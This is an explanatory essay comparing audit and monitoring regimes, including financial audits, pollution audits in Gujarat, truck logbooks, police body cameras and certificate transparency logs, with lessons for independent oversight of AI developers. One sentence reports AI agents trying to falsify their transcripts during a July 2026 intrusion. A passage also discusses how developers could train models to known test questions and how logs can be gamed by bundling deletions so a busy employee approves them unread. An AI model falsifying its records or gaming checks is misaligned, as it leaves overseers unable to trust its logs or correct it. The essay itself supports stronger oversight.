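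Congress was more cautious about the auditor's dependence on the client. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague every five years. The company still pays the auditor, however, and can keep the same firm indefinitely.

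The Act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the failings they find in individual audits, but criticism of a firm's general quality controls stays confidential if the firm satisfies the board within twelve months that it has dealt with the problem. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but it also keeps some failings from the investors who rely on their work.

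### The PCAOB in 2026

The board has survived, with new leaders and less money. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026. In Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026), the SEC's chairman promises a new era of "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

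The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, as Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The board took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the board was preparing to close the office that represented investors.

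Other changes could strengthen or weaken oversight. Logothetis intends to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). He has also ordered a consultation on which parts of a delayed standard for firms' quality controls are unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). On 10 November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

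Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that the six largest firms' inspection results improved. The firms may be auditing better, or the inspectors may be finding fewer of the problems that exist. The results alone don't show which, just as a drop in recorded breaches in an AI log doesn't show whether the AI is behaving better or fewer of its breaches are being detected.

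### Does inspection improve audits?

Phillip Lamoreaux avoided this problem in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but China and several European countries refused for years to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux could therefore compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, among auditors who worked for the same American market under similar rules.

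Auditors within inspectors' reach issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no systematic difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began. The study was not a true experiment, because governments rather than chance decided which auditors were exposed to inspection. The extra warnings could also come from nervous auditors protecting themselves, though the fall in signs of manipulation is harder to explain that way. The study is good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors work.

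Inspection can also change how auditors cheat. In 2019 KPMG, another of the largest firms, paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that staff had used stolen information about which audits the PCAOB was going to inspect. They had altered the files of those audits. The staff plainly cared about inspection, but they responded by improving the paperwork of the chosen audits after investors had already received the auditor's opinion. This kind of check depends on keeping the sample secret.

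The penalties for a bad inspection are partly commercial. Many of the more than 250 audit committee chairs the PCAOB interviewed in 2025 said they used inspection reports to compare their auditor with its rivals, according to Mondaq. The reports can help a committee find a strict auditor if it wants one, but they are of little use to shareholders if the committee would prefer an easy audit.

### How much fraud goes unseen

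A count of known frauds cannot show how many auditors, regulators and investors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the fall of Andersen to estimate that number. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors when journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, suspected them. These clients therefore came under much closer scrutiny than other companies, for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct.

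The calculation needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their existing frauds. The chance of detection in normal times is then

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught

Suppose 9 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 9 per cent of other companies are committing fraud. Scrutiny exposes all those committing fraud among the former clients, so 9 in every 100 are caught. If only 3 in every 100 of the other companies are caught, the normal detection rate is 3 ÷ 9, or one third.

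Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The detection rate varied with the definition:

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts later corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
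| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate, which combines the first two rows, is that a third of corporate fraud comes to light (95 per cent confidence interval: 24 to 45 per cent). From this they estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that fraud destroys 1.6 per cent of the value of shares annually, or $830 billion in 2021. Falco and colleagues say people trust audited accounts "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud (like Enron 2001)", but by these estimates that exception covers about one in ten large listed companies in an average year.

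The assumptions hold up fairly well. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies between 1998 and 2000 on eight measures of fraud or its warning signs. The gap in detection also disappeared in 2004–2006, once the special scrutiny had faded. If new auditors still missed some frauds, the true detection rate is even lower than a third. It could also be higher, because a nervous new auditor may demand corrections to accounts that were merely debatable. Companies settled nearly all these cases out of court, so "fraud" here means a serious allegation rather than proven intent.

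The study measures detection, not deterrence. Nobody foresaw Andersen's collapse, so nobody could have avoided fraud in the 1990s for fear of it. But the study's estimate of a one-third chance of detection implies that, even if every detected fraud were punished, the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain to deter fraud. Dyck and colleagues also calculate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would repay its compliance costs if it cut the share of companies starting a fraud by one percentage point. It is hard to establish whether the Act did so, because it applied to almost every listed company at once.

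In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same three economists studied every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in exposing fraud than investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to speak up if their work gave them access to the information or if they stood to receive a reward. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists with a big story. A log of AI behaviour is therefore more likely to expose misconduct if employees can read it and have some protection or reward for reporting what they find.

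### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Enron scandal raised the suspicion that payment had corrupted the auditor, but a single scandal cannot prove it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, western India, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

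The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, could serve a plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and testing the samples, and many auditors were evidently making the numbers up.

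The experiment covered 473 plants. Half kept the existing system, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to a new one:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A common fund |
| Size of the fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team re-measured 20% of readings, unannounced |
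| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To learn how honest the existing system was, the researchers also sent the second team to some ordinary plants near the end. Auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the second team found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look compliant but not suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

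Under the new system such false reports fell by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time. Using the same people and instruments, they reported more pollution at the plants where they were independent of the client and could not lose a customer over a bad report. The fall therefore did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

Six months after the last audit visit, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which allows comparison across different pollutants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

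The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports exposed moderate polluters too, but these plants had little to fear because the regulator reserved its penalties mostly for extreme polluters. When its own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water in more than 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

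The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. The estimated fall in pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The experiment also cannot distinguish plants that cleaned up because they feared an honest report from plants that cleaned up after the regulator had received one.

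It also cannot show which reform mattered most, since all of them were introduced together. One clue is that auditors' readings rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other in any case. Higher fees would only have made dishonest auditors richer if nobody checked their work, and auditors who were checked but not randomly assigned would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

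### Certain audits in Indonesia

The reform in Gujarat made auditors more honest without making audits more common. Olken's experiment on Indonesian village roads instead made an audit almost certain. The auditors worked for a government agency that the villages neither chose nor paid. They were also reasonably reliable, since Olken's own engineers found less money missing in villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checks.

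Missing spending on the roads was 27.7 per cent in villages that expected no special audit and 19.2 per cent in villages that expected one. Estimates of the reduction range from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether they include smaller works such as culverts. Olken found about the same reduction in villages that auditors visited both during and after construction as in villages they visited only afterwards. So officials stole less because they expected an audit, not because auditors corrected them during construction. Few studies of audits isolate this deterrent effect so well.

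The effect was strongest where the village head faced an election within two years, and the estimates imply that missing spending there would fall to about 6 per cent. Prosecutors rarely acted on an audit, but voters could. Both experiments suggest that an honest record deters people less when they have little to lose from it. In Gujarat the moderate polluters carried on polluting, and in Indonesia officials with no election ahead stole more than those who faced one soon.

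### AI evaluators who depend on the developer

An outside evaluator of an AI system needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models, internal logs and test results. Even an evaluator that charges no fee may lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, can get access to a company such as OpenAI only on terms the company accepts. The developer may also decide which model the evaluator sees, for how long, and what it can publish. A developer's power over its evaluator therefore comes more often from controlling access than from paying the fee, which was the source of the plant's power over its auditor in Gujarat.

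Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that audits run by the industry lack credibility and can do harm by making unsafe practices look respectable. They propose a permanent board to set and update standards for AI audits, and they point to finance, where auditors see confidential material without publishing it. The board would be useful, but standards alone would not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, set procedures and a standard form, yet many reported invented numbers.

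A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would change who appoints the evaluator. Suppose ten developers paid into a fund according to their size, and an independent body used the money to assign each developer an evaluator for three years. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If the first evaluator had reported that a model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests and the second team measured 80 per cent, the first would have to explain the difference or lose future work. AI tests are in some ways easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model, while the water in a river changes between readings.

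The repeated tests would have to stay secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them without making it any safer, much as KPMG's staff tidied only the audits that inspectors were going to review. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, but outsiders learned this only later. The Gujarat audits had a related weakness even after the reform. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment only on the day of the visit.

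Finance has never gone as far as Gujarat. In 2002 three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The European Union introduced compulsory rotation in 2014, generally after ten years, although the company still picks the next firm. An auditor needs time to understand a complicated business, and random assignment every year would waste that knowledge, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, because a newcomer may not know where a developer keeps its most revealing logs.

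Under the PCAOB's compromise, listed companies and brokers fund most of its work through a compulsory fee, but neither they nor their auditors can choose the inspectors. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's second measuring team than to its random assignment of auditors. A similar body for AI could let developers keep choosing their evaluators while it re-examined some of the evaluators' work. Evaluators would then have to consider the inspector's opinion as well as the client's.

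### Access without a legal duty

A developer that is not required to admit outside evaluators can refuse such terms. An evaluator who demands unannounced checks, full logs and the right to publish may lose the job to a less demanding rival, or the developer may do without an evaluator. On this view, limited access is better than none, because an evaluator who accepts a confidentiality clause may still find a dangerous fault and persuade the company to fix it. If every evaluator insisted on the Gujarat terms, outsiders might learn less about AI systems than they do now.

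The experiment supports this objection. Plants in Gujarat accepted assigned auditors under a court-ordered scheme in which failing to submit an audit could lead to closure and the loss of water and electricity. About 30 per cent of the plants in the new system still failed to submit a report in any given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Companies likewise accept PCAOB inspection of their auditors because they cannot otherwise sell shares to the American public.

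But the objection is a reason to create a legal duty, and it does not make a voluntary evaluation equivalent to an audit. A developer that wants to find its own mistakes will learn from a friendly evaluator, but one that intends to hide a broken promise can keep the evaluator away from the relevant logs. A voluntary evaluation adds little to the chance of detection in that case, and the developer knows this when it decides whether to break the promise.

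Evaluators can reduce the problem without waiting for a law by publishing the terms of their access along with their results. A report could state who paid, which logs the evaluator requested, which the developer withheld and whether the developer could veto publication. Customers and insurers could then treat a refusal to share logs as a warning. This would give developers some reason to agree to stricter terms if enough customers and insurers were willing to take their business elsewhere.

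## Electronic logbooks in trucks and body cameras on police officers

An outside evaluator may see an AI company's work for only a few weeks, while a recorder built into the work could run every day. American regulators require electronic logbooks that record truck drivers' working hours, and many police departments put cameras on their officers. Supporters hoped these recorders would reduce crashes and police violence, and researchers have measured both.

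### Why regulators replaced paper logs

Federal rules have limited the hours of long-distance truckers since 1937. Drivers, employers and customers have evaded the limits since then when money was at stake, according to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, which discusses a book on surveillance in trucking. Under the main rule today, a driver who has had ten hours off may drive for at most 11 hours, all within the next 14.

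Drivers used to show their compliance by drawing a line on a paper grid to mark when they drove, did other work or rested. Truck News' *Hours-of-service cheating hasn’t disappeared in the ELD era. It has simply evolved* explains that a driver who had gone over the hours limit could redraw the line or keep a second logbook for inspectors. Roadside inspectors had little to check the logbook against.

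An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the truck's engine and records the time, location, miles driven, engine hours, and the identity of the driver, vehicle and company. The federal specification, *Functional Requirements*, requires the device to log driving time even if nobody has signed in, and to assign it to an "unidentified driver". It does not require the device to record speed, braking or steering.

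The Department of Transportation set out the requirement in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015) and predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017, and penalties for driving without a device became stricter on 1 April 2018.

### Fewer hours violations, but no fewer crashes

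Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that prediction in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*. They used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Their comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. The mandate changed little for them, so any change in their record probably had another cause, such as heavier traffic. A larger change among small carriers could then be an effect of the mandate.

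Hours violations fell by 43 per cent among carriers with a single truck. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* gives the raw figures for independent owner-operators. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 per cent of inspections before the mandate, 8 per cent in the first months and 6 per cent under strict enforcement. Some of this fall may not reflect shorter hours, because the count includes missing logs and the devices fill in logs automatically. But the devices also made long hours easier to detect, which should have pushed the count up, so drivers very likely did cut their hours. The rate then levelled off. The researchers suggest that inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still think cheating is worth the risk.

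Crashes did not fall after the electronic logging mandate. Owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while large carriers had slightly fewer, though that decrease could be due to chance. After allowing for the volume of freight and the number of registered carriers, the researchers still found no improvement among small carriers and some signs of a rise in crashes. Balthrop goes further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying that worse driving probably caused more accidents. There is stronger evidence that the mandate failed to reduce crashes than that it increased them.

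Unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often, became more common. Violations by single-truck carriers rose by 26 per cent in the published analysis. In the raw counts, violations by owner-operators rose from 248 a week to 356, or more than 43 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for large carriers.

### How displacement works

Most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver has a 660-mile trip and normally averages 55 miles an hour, so the trip takes 12 hours. With a paper log, he could drive for 12 hours and write down the legal limit of 11. With an electronic device, he can stop 55 miles short and lose the pay, or average 60 miles an hour and arrive on time. If he speeds up, an inspector who checks only his hours will find nothing wrong.

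This is displacement, a shift from recorded conduct to harmful conduct that is not recorded. It can cancel out the benefit of a recorder even when the recorder deters the conduct it captures. In trucking, the harm could outweigh the benefit, because earlier research had linked fatal truck crashes much more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

The weak link between fatigue and crashes also offers a simpler explanation for the crash figures. If long hours caused few crashes to begin with, shortening them would have prevented few, whether or not anyone drove faster. The case for displacement therefore depends on the rise in unsafe driving, and the data on that are less certain. They reflect whom police choose to stop, and the researchers compared groups of carriers rather than following individual drivers. Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, told CCJ's *An alternative take on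 speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. But he compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, and the mandate was already in force for more than three months of his "before" period. An industry-wide total could also hide a rise among small carriers. Displacement remains the best explanation for a rise concentrated among the drivers whose hours the mandate had cut.

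### Tampering with the device

American manufacturers have been allowed to certify their own devices as meeting the federal standard. In November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the trucking regulator, removed 121 devices from its approved list, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* describes some of the methods investigators found. Companies could phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving. In a video the government released, a driver makes such a call and has 14 more hours on his clock within seconds. Other logs hid driving time by showing trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

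The regulator later restored one of the devices. Carriers have until 12 January 2027 to replace the rest, as Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports, and in the meantime their drivers may go back to paper logs.

Nobody knows how common such tampering was in 2018, so the fall in hours violations may be smaller than it looks. Inspectors can catch some false logs by comparing them with other evidence. Truck News reports a case in which somebody had apparently shifted a driver's records back by several days, hiding nearly 21 hours of driving. Investigators noticed only when they checked his fuel receipts.

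A study by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an inspectors' organisation, found that carriers that tamper with electronic logbooks have a crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than other carriers (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). The alliance warns that this is only an association. A company that falsifies hours may also neglect its brakes, which could explain some of the crashes.

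Canada requires an accredited outside laboratory to test each device. It has approved and removed far fewer devices than the United States, though Truck News notes that nobody has established whether this reduces cheating. The main American trucking association now wants independent certification too, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*.

### Body cameras in Washington

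Electronic logbooks record truck drivers' hours because legislators believe that tired drivers cause crashes, whereas police body cameras can record the harm itself, such as an officer hitting someone who has already surrendered. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) describes an early trial in Rialto, California, in which 54 officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them.

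A much larger trial found no such effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly gave cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and left the rest without. Department rules told officers to start recording as soon as they received a call or began a stop of their own. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any results, then followed the officers for at least seven months.

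Officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by an estimated 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers, but the margin of error ran from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Public complaints were also slightly higher, but that difference could also be due to chance. The cameras did not clearly help as documentation either. Yokum and colleagues found no significant difference in what happened to arrest charges in court, although they could track only the initial charges.

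One weakness is that the figures for force came from the officers' own reports. If officers with cameras used less force but reported a larger share of it, the two changes could have cancelled out. Yokum and colleagues think a large hidden improvement is implausible, but they had no independent measure of force like the road samples that Olken's engineers dug up in Indonesia.

### Why the cameras may have made no difference

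Force and complaints did not change after the cameras arrived, either among officers who had them or among those who did not. This counts against the possibility that the cameras improved everyone's conduct and hid the difference between the groups, which could have happened because about a third of calls involved officers from both. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had whatever effect cameras can have. But Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are filming, and again found no effect.

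Washington's police may also have been behaving fairly well already. From 2001 to 2008 the department worked under an agreement with the Justice Department to reform its use of force, which may have left less misconduct for cameras to deter. If so, the cameras should have helped more in districts with worse records. The seven districts differed substantially at the start, but none showed a significant effect. This test is weak because each district had only a fraction of the officers.

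Officers may also not have expected anyone to watch the recordings. Each officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging a little over 11 minutes. For 1,189 officers, that is roughly 145,000 hours a year, enough to occupy 80 people full-time. Supervisors could have watched only a small part of it, and a recording does little to make detection more certain if nobody is likely to watch it. The trial cannot confirm this explanation because it did not compare officers whose footage supervisors reviewed often with officers whose footage they rarely reviewed. An experiment that varied the rate of review would be more informative than another comparison of cameras with no cameras.

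### When officers choose what to record

Ariel and colleagues combined ten trials, in which police departments randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. On average the cameras had no effect on force. The instructions were to record every encounter from the moment an officer left the car, and to tell people that the camera was on, but many departments let officers decide for themselves. Ariel and colleagues therefore divided the trials by how much choice officers had:

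| Officers' choice over recording | Trials | Officers | Reported force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Free choice on camera shifts, no cameras on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Free choice on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

The last row is weak evidence about cameras, because officers could use them on both kinds of shift. The contrast between the first two rows is striking, but only the cameras were assigned at random. Departments decided how much choice to allow officers, and a department that makes its officers follow a recording rule may also supervise them more closely in other ways. The 37 per cent fall comes from only 160 officers, and two of the three trials had fewer than 25 officers each.

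The 71 per cent rise is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switch cameras on when an encounter is already turning violent, and that doing so may provoke the suspect further. Provocation could produce the rise, but the timing cannot do so by itself, because the trials compared whole shifts, not filmed encounters with unfilmed ones. Officers may also have reported force more readily when they knew it was on video.

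The Washington trial counts against the conclusion that cameras work whenever officers must keep them on. Its officers had a strict rule and mostly followed it. On 98 per cent of days in 2016, the department had on average at least one video for every call that involved an officer with a camera. That figure does not cover when recording began, so it might still matter whether officers turned their cameras on before an encounter became tense. But the Washington trial was larger than the other ten combined and assigned cameras to individual officers, so its result is the better guide.

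### Control over the record and the choice of measure

An electronic logbook starts recording when the truck moves, so a driver has less control over it than a police officer has over a body camera with a button. The 2026 fraud was possible because carriers could get the record changed afterwards with the manufacturer's help. An AI developer can usually control both when its own logs record and whether they are changed later. Sometimes the AI system has some of this control too, as when agents tried to falsify their transcripts in the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

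Borrowing the "unidentified driver" rule for AI logs would help. A log could open an entry automatically whenever a model starts to run, so switching off the detailed recording would leave a visible gap. An auditor could then compare the number of runs with the data centre's bill, as the trucking investigators did with fuel receipts. A developer that owns its data centres would be harder to check because it would also produce the bill.

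A regulator with complete logs could still measure the wrong thing. Suppose it counts how often the hospital's agent deletes data without an employee's approval. The company could bring that number to zero by bundling 500 deletions into one request, which a busy employee approves without reading. The hospital would lose as many records as before, but the log would show no violations.

Serious harm is often too rare to use in judging a single company, so regulators need stand-ins such as driving hours or missing approvals. But they can collect figures on harm across the whole industry from people who do not keep the logs. Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that crashes had not fallen, which they could show only because the government already counted crashes separately from drivers' hours.

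## Public logs of website certificates

Browser makers require companies that issue website certificates to record them in public logs, whose design exposes later changes. These companies face closer scrutiny than truck carriers, because anyone can read the certificate logs, while inspectors usually see a truck's electronic logbook only when they stop the truck. Some logbook manufacturers also helped carriers rewrite their records.

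### What a certificate is for

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The bank's server presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs this file after checking that whoever asked for it controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate if one of them has signed it.

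The weakness is that any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website. Even if the bank chooses a careful authority, a careless one in another country can give a stranger a certificate in the bank's name.

Criminals or spies can also break into an authority, as happened at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff discovered the problem nine days later and revoked the false certificates they could find, but they missed one for google.com. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. For weeks somebody used the missed certificate to intercept traffic meant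 for Google, affecting about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning that his Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites that other websites could not count on.

Investigators could not determine the full extent of the damage from DigiNotar's own logs, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held them and there were signs of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within a week of the warning, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

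### From submission to a permanent log

The attack prompted engineers at Google to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original standard, which a revised version has since replaced. An authority first sends a log a preliminary version of the certificate, along with the signatures that link it to a recognised authority. The log stores these signatures so that the authority cannot escape blame. Wrongly issuing the preliminary version counts as wrongly issuing the certificate.

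The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, commonly 24 hours. The certificate authority can put the timestamp in the finished certificate. The operator periodically adds new entries to a Merkle tree, the branching arrangement of hashes that Crosby and Wallach used to shorten proofs, and signs the hash at the top, called the root.

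Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the eight fingerprints in neighbouring pairs to get four, the four to get two, and the two to get the root. An auditor has certificate 3 and the signed root, and wants an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. The log supplies three fingerprints:

| Step | The auditor has the fingerprint of | The log supplies the fingerprint of | Hashing the two gives the fingerprint of |
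|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate 3 | Certificate 4 | Certificates 3–4 |
| 2 | Certificates 3–4 | Certificates 1–2 | Certificates 1–4 |
| 3 | Certificates 1–4 | Certificates 5–8 | Certificates 1–8 (the root) |

If the result matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. An operator who had left it out would need to find false hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible. The auditor does not need to see the other seven certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs 30 hashes (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

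A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log contained only certificates 1–4. The log now supplies the fingerprint of certificates 5–8, and the auditor hashes it together with the old root. The result matches the new root only if the first four certificates are unchanged, so the check fails if the operator has removed certificate 2.

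As with a hash chain, a dishonest operator could still show different logs to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the signed roots they receive. Two conflicting signed roots prove that the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues left the method of comparison for later work.

### Monitors and browsers

Laurie and colleagues state that the logs neither prevent nor detect false certificates. Detection depends on monitors, programs that download every new entry and look for particular names. If a bank's monitor finds a certificate the bank never requested, the bank can ask the authority to revoke it.

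Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains. This gives authorities a reason to use the logs. It also means that an attacker who steals an authority's signing key has to log a false certificate for those browsers to accept it. The public can then see the certificate, though it may take a day to appear. Under this rule, Google could have found DigiNotar's false google.com certificate soon after the intruder issued it.

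The Merkle tree protects the entries in the log, but the browsers' rule that certificates must be logged makes the log nearly complete. The rule works because a false certificate is useless to an attacker unless a browser accepts it.

### Symantec's test certificates

Chrome's first logging requirement applied to certificates issued from January 2015 with "extended validation", which involves stricter identity checks. That September, Google found an extended validation certificate for google.com that it had not requested, SecurityWeek reported. The certificate came from an authority owned by Symantec, an American security company, which said its staff had issued it as a test.

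Symantec at first admitted to 23 such test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says he and his colleagues at Google found more with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, along with 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice to 2009. Symantec argued that the rules had allowed tests with unregistered names until April 2014, but it continued these tests after then.

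The logs quickly showed that Symantec's account was incomplete. They had not deterred the original breach, since Symantec's staff issued a test certificate for google.com that went into a log Google could read. The staff may not have thought of a test as misconduct, or may never have considered that anyone would check the log.

Symantec dismissed some of the employees responsible, and Google required it to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, a post on a public forum drew attention to more questionable Symantec certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google concluded that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, as gHacks' *Google* reports. The earlier dismissals had not fixed this wider problem.

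Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) described how Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, by Chromium, the project behind Chrome's software, describes the first two stages. Chrome stopped accepting certificates issued after 1 December 2017, then those issued before June 2016, when full logging began. The rest were due to follow in late 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

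### Entrust's broken commitments

In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed its recent errors on misreading the industry's rules and said that its attempts to fix those errors had caused more, unrelated to security. Mozilla also withdrew trust from new Entrust certificates, and Entrust arranged to supply its customers through another authority, SSL.com, according to Cloudflare.

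Google based its case on Entrust's record in public incident reports, which describe what went wrong and what the authority will do about it. The six years began around the time Chrome was removing Symantec, so Entrust knew what browser makers could do to a large authority, but it still did not improve enough to satisfy them. It may have expected them to forgive each lapse separately, but Google judged the lapses together.

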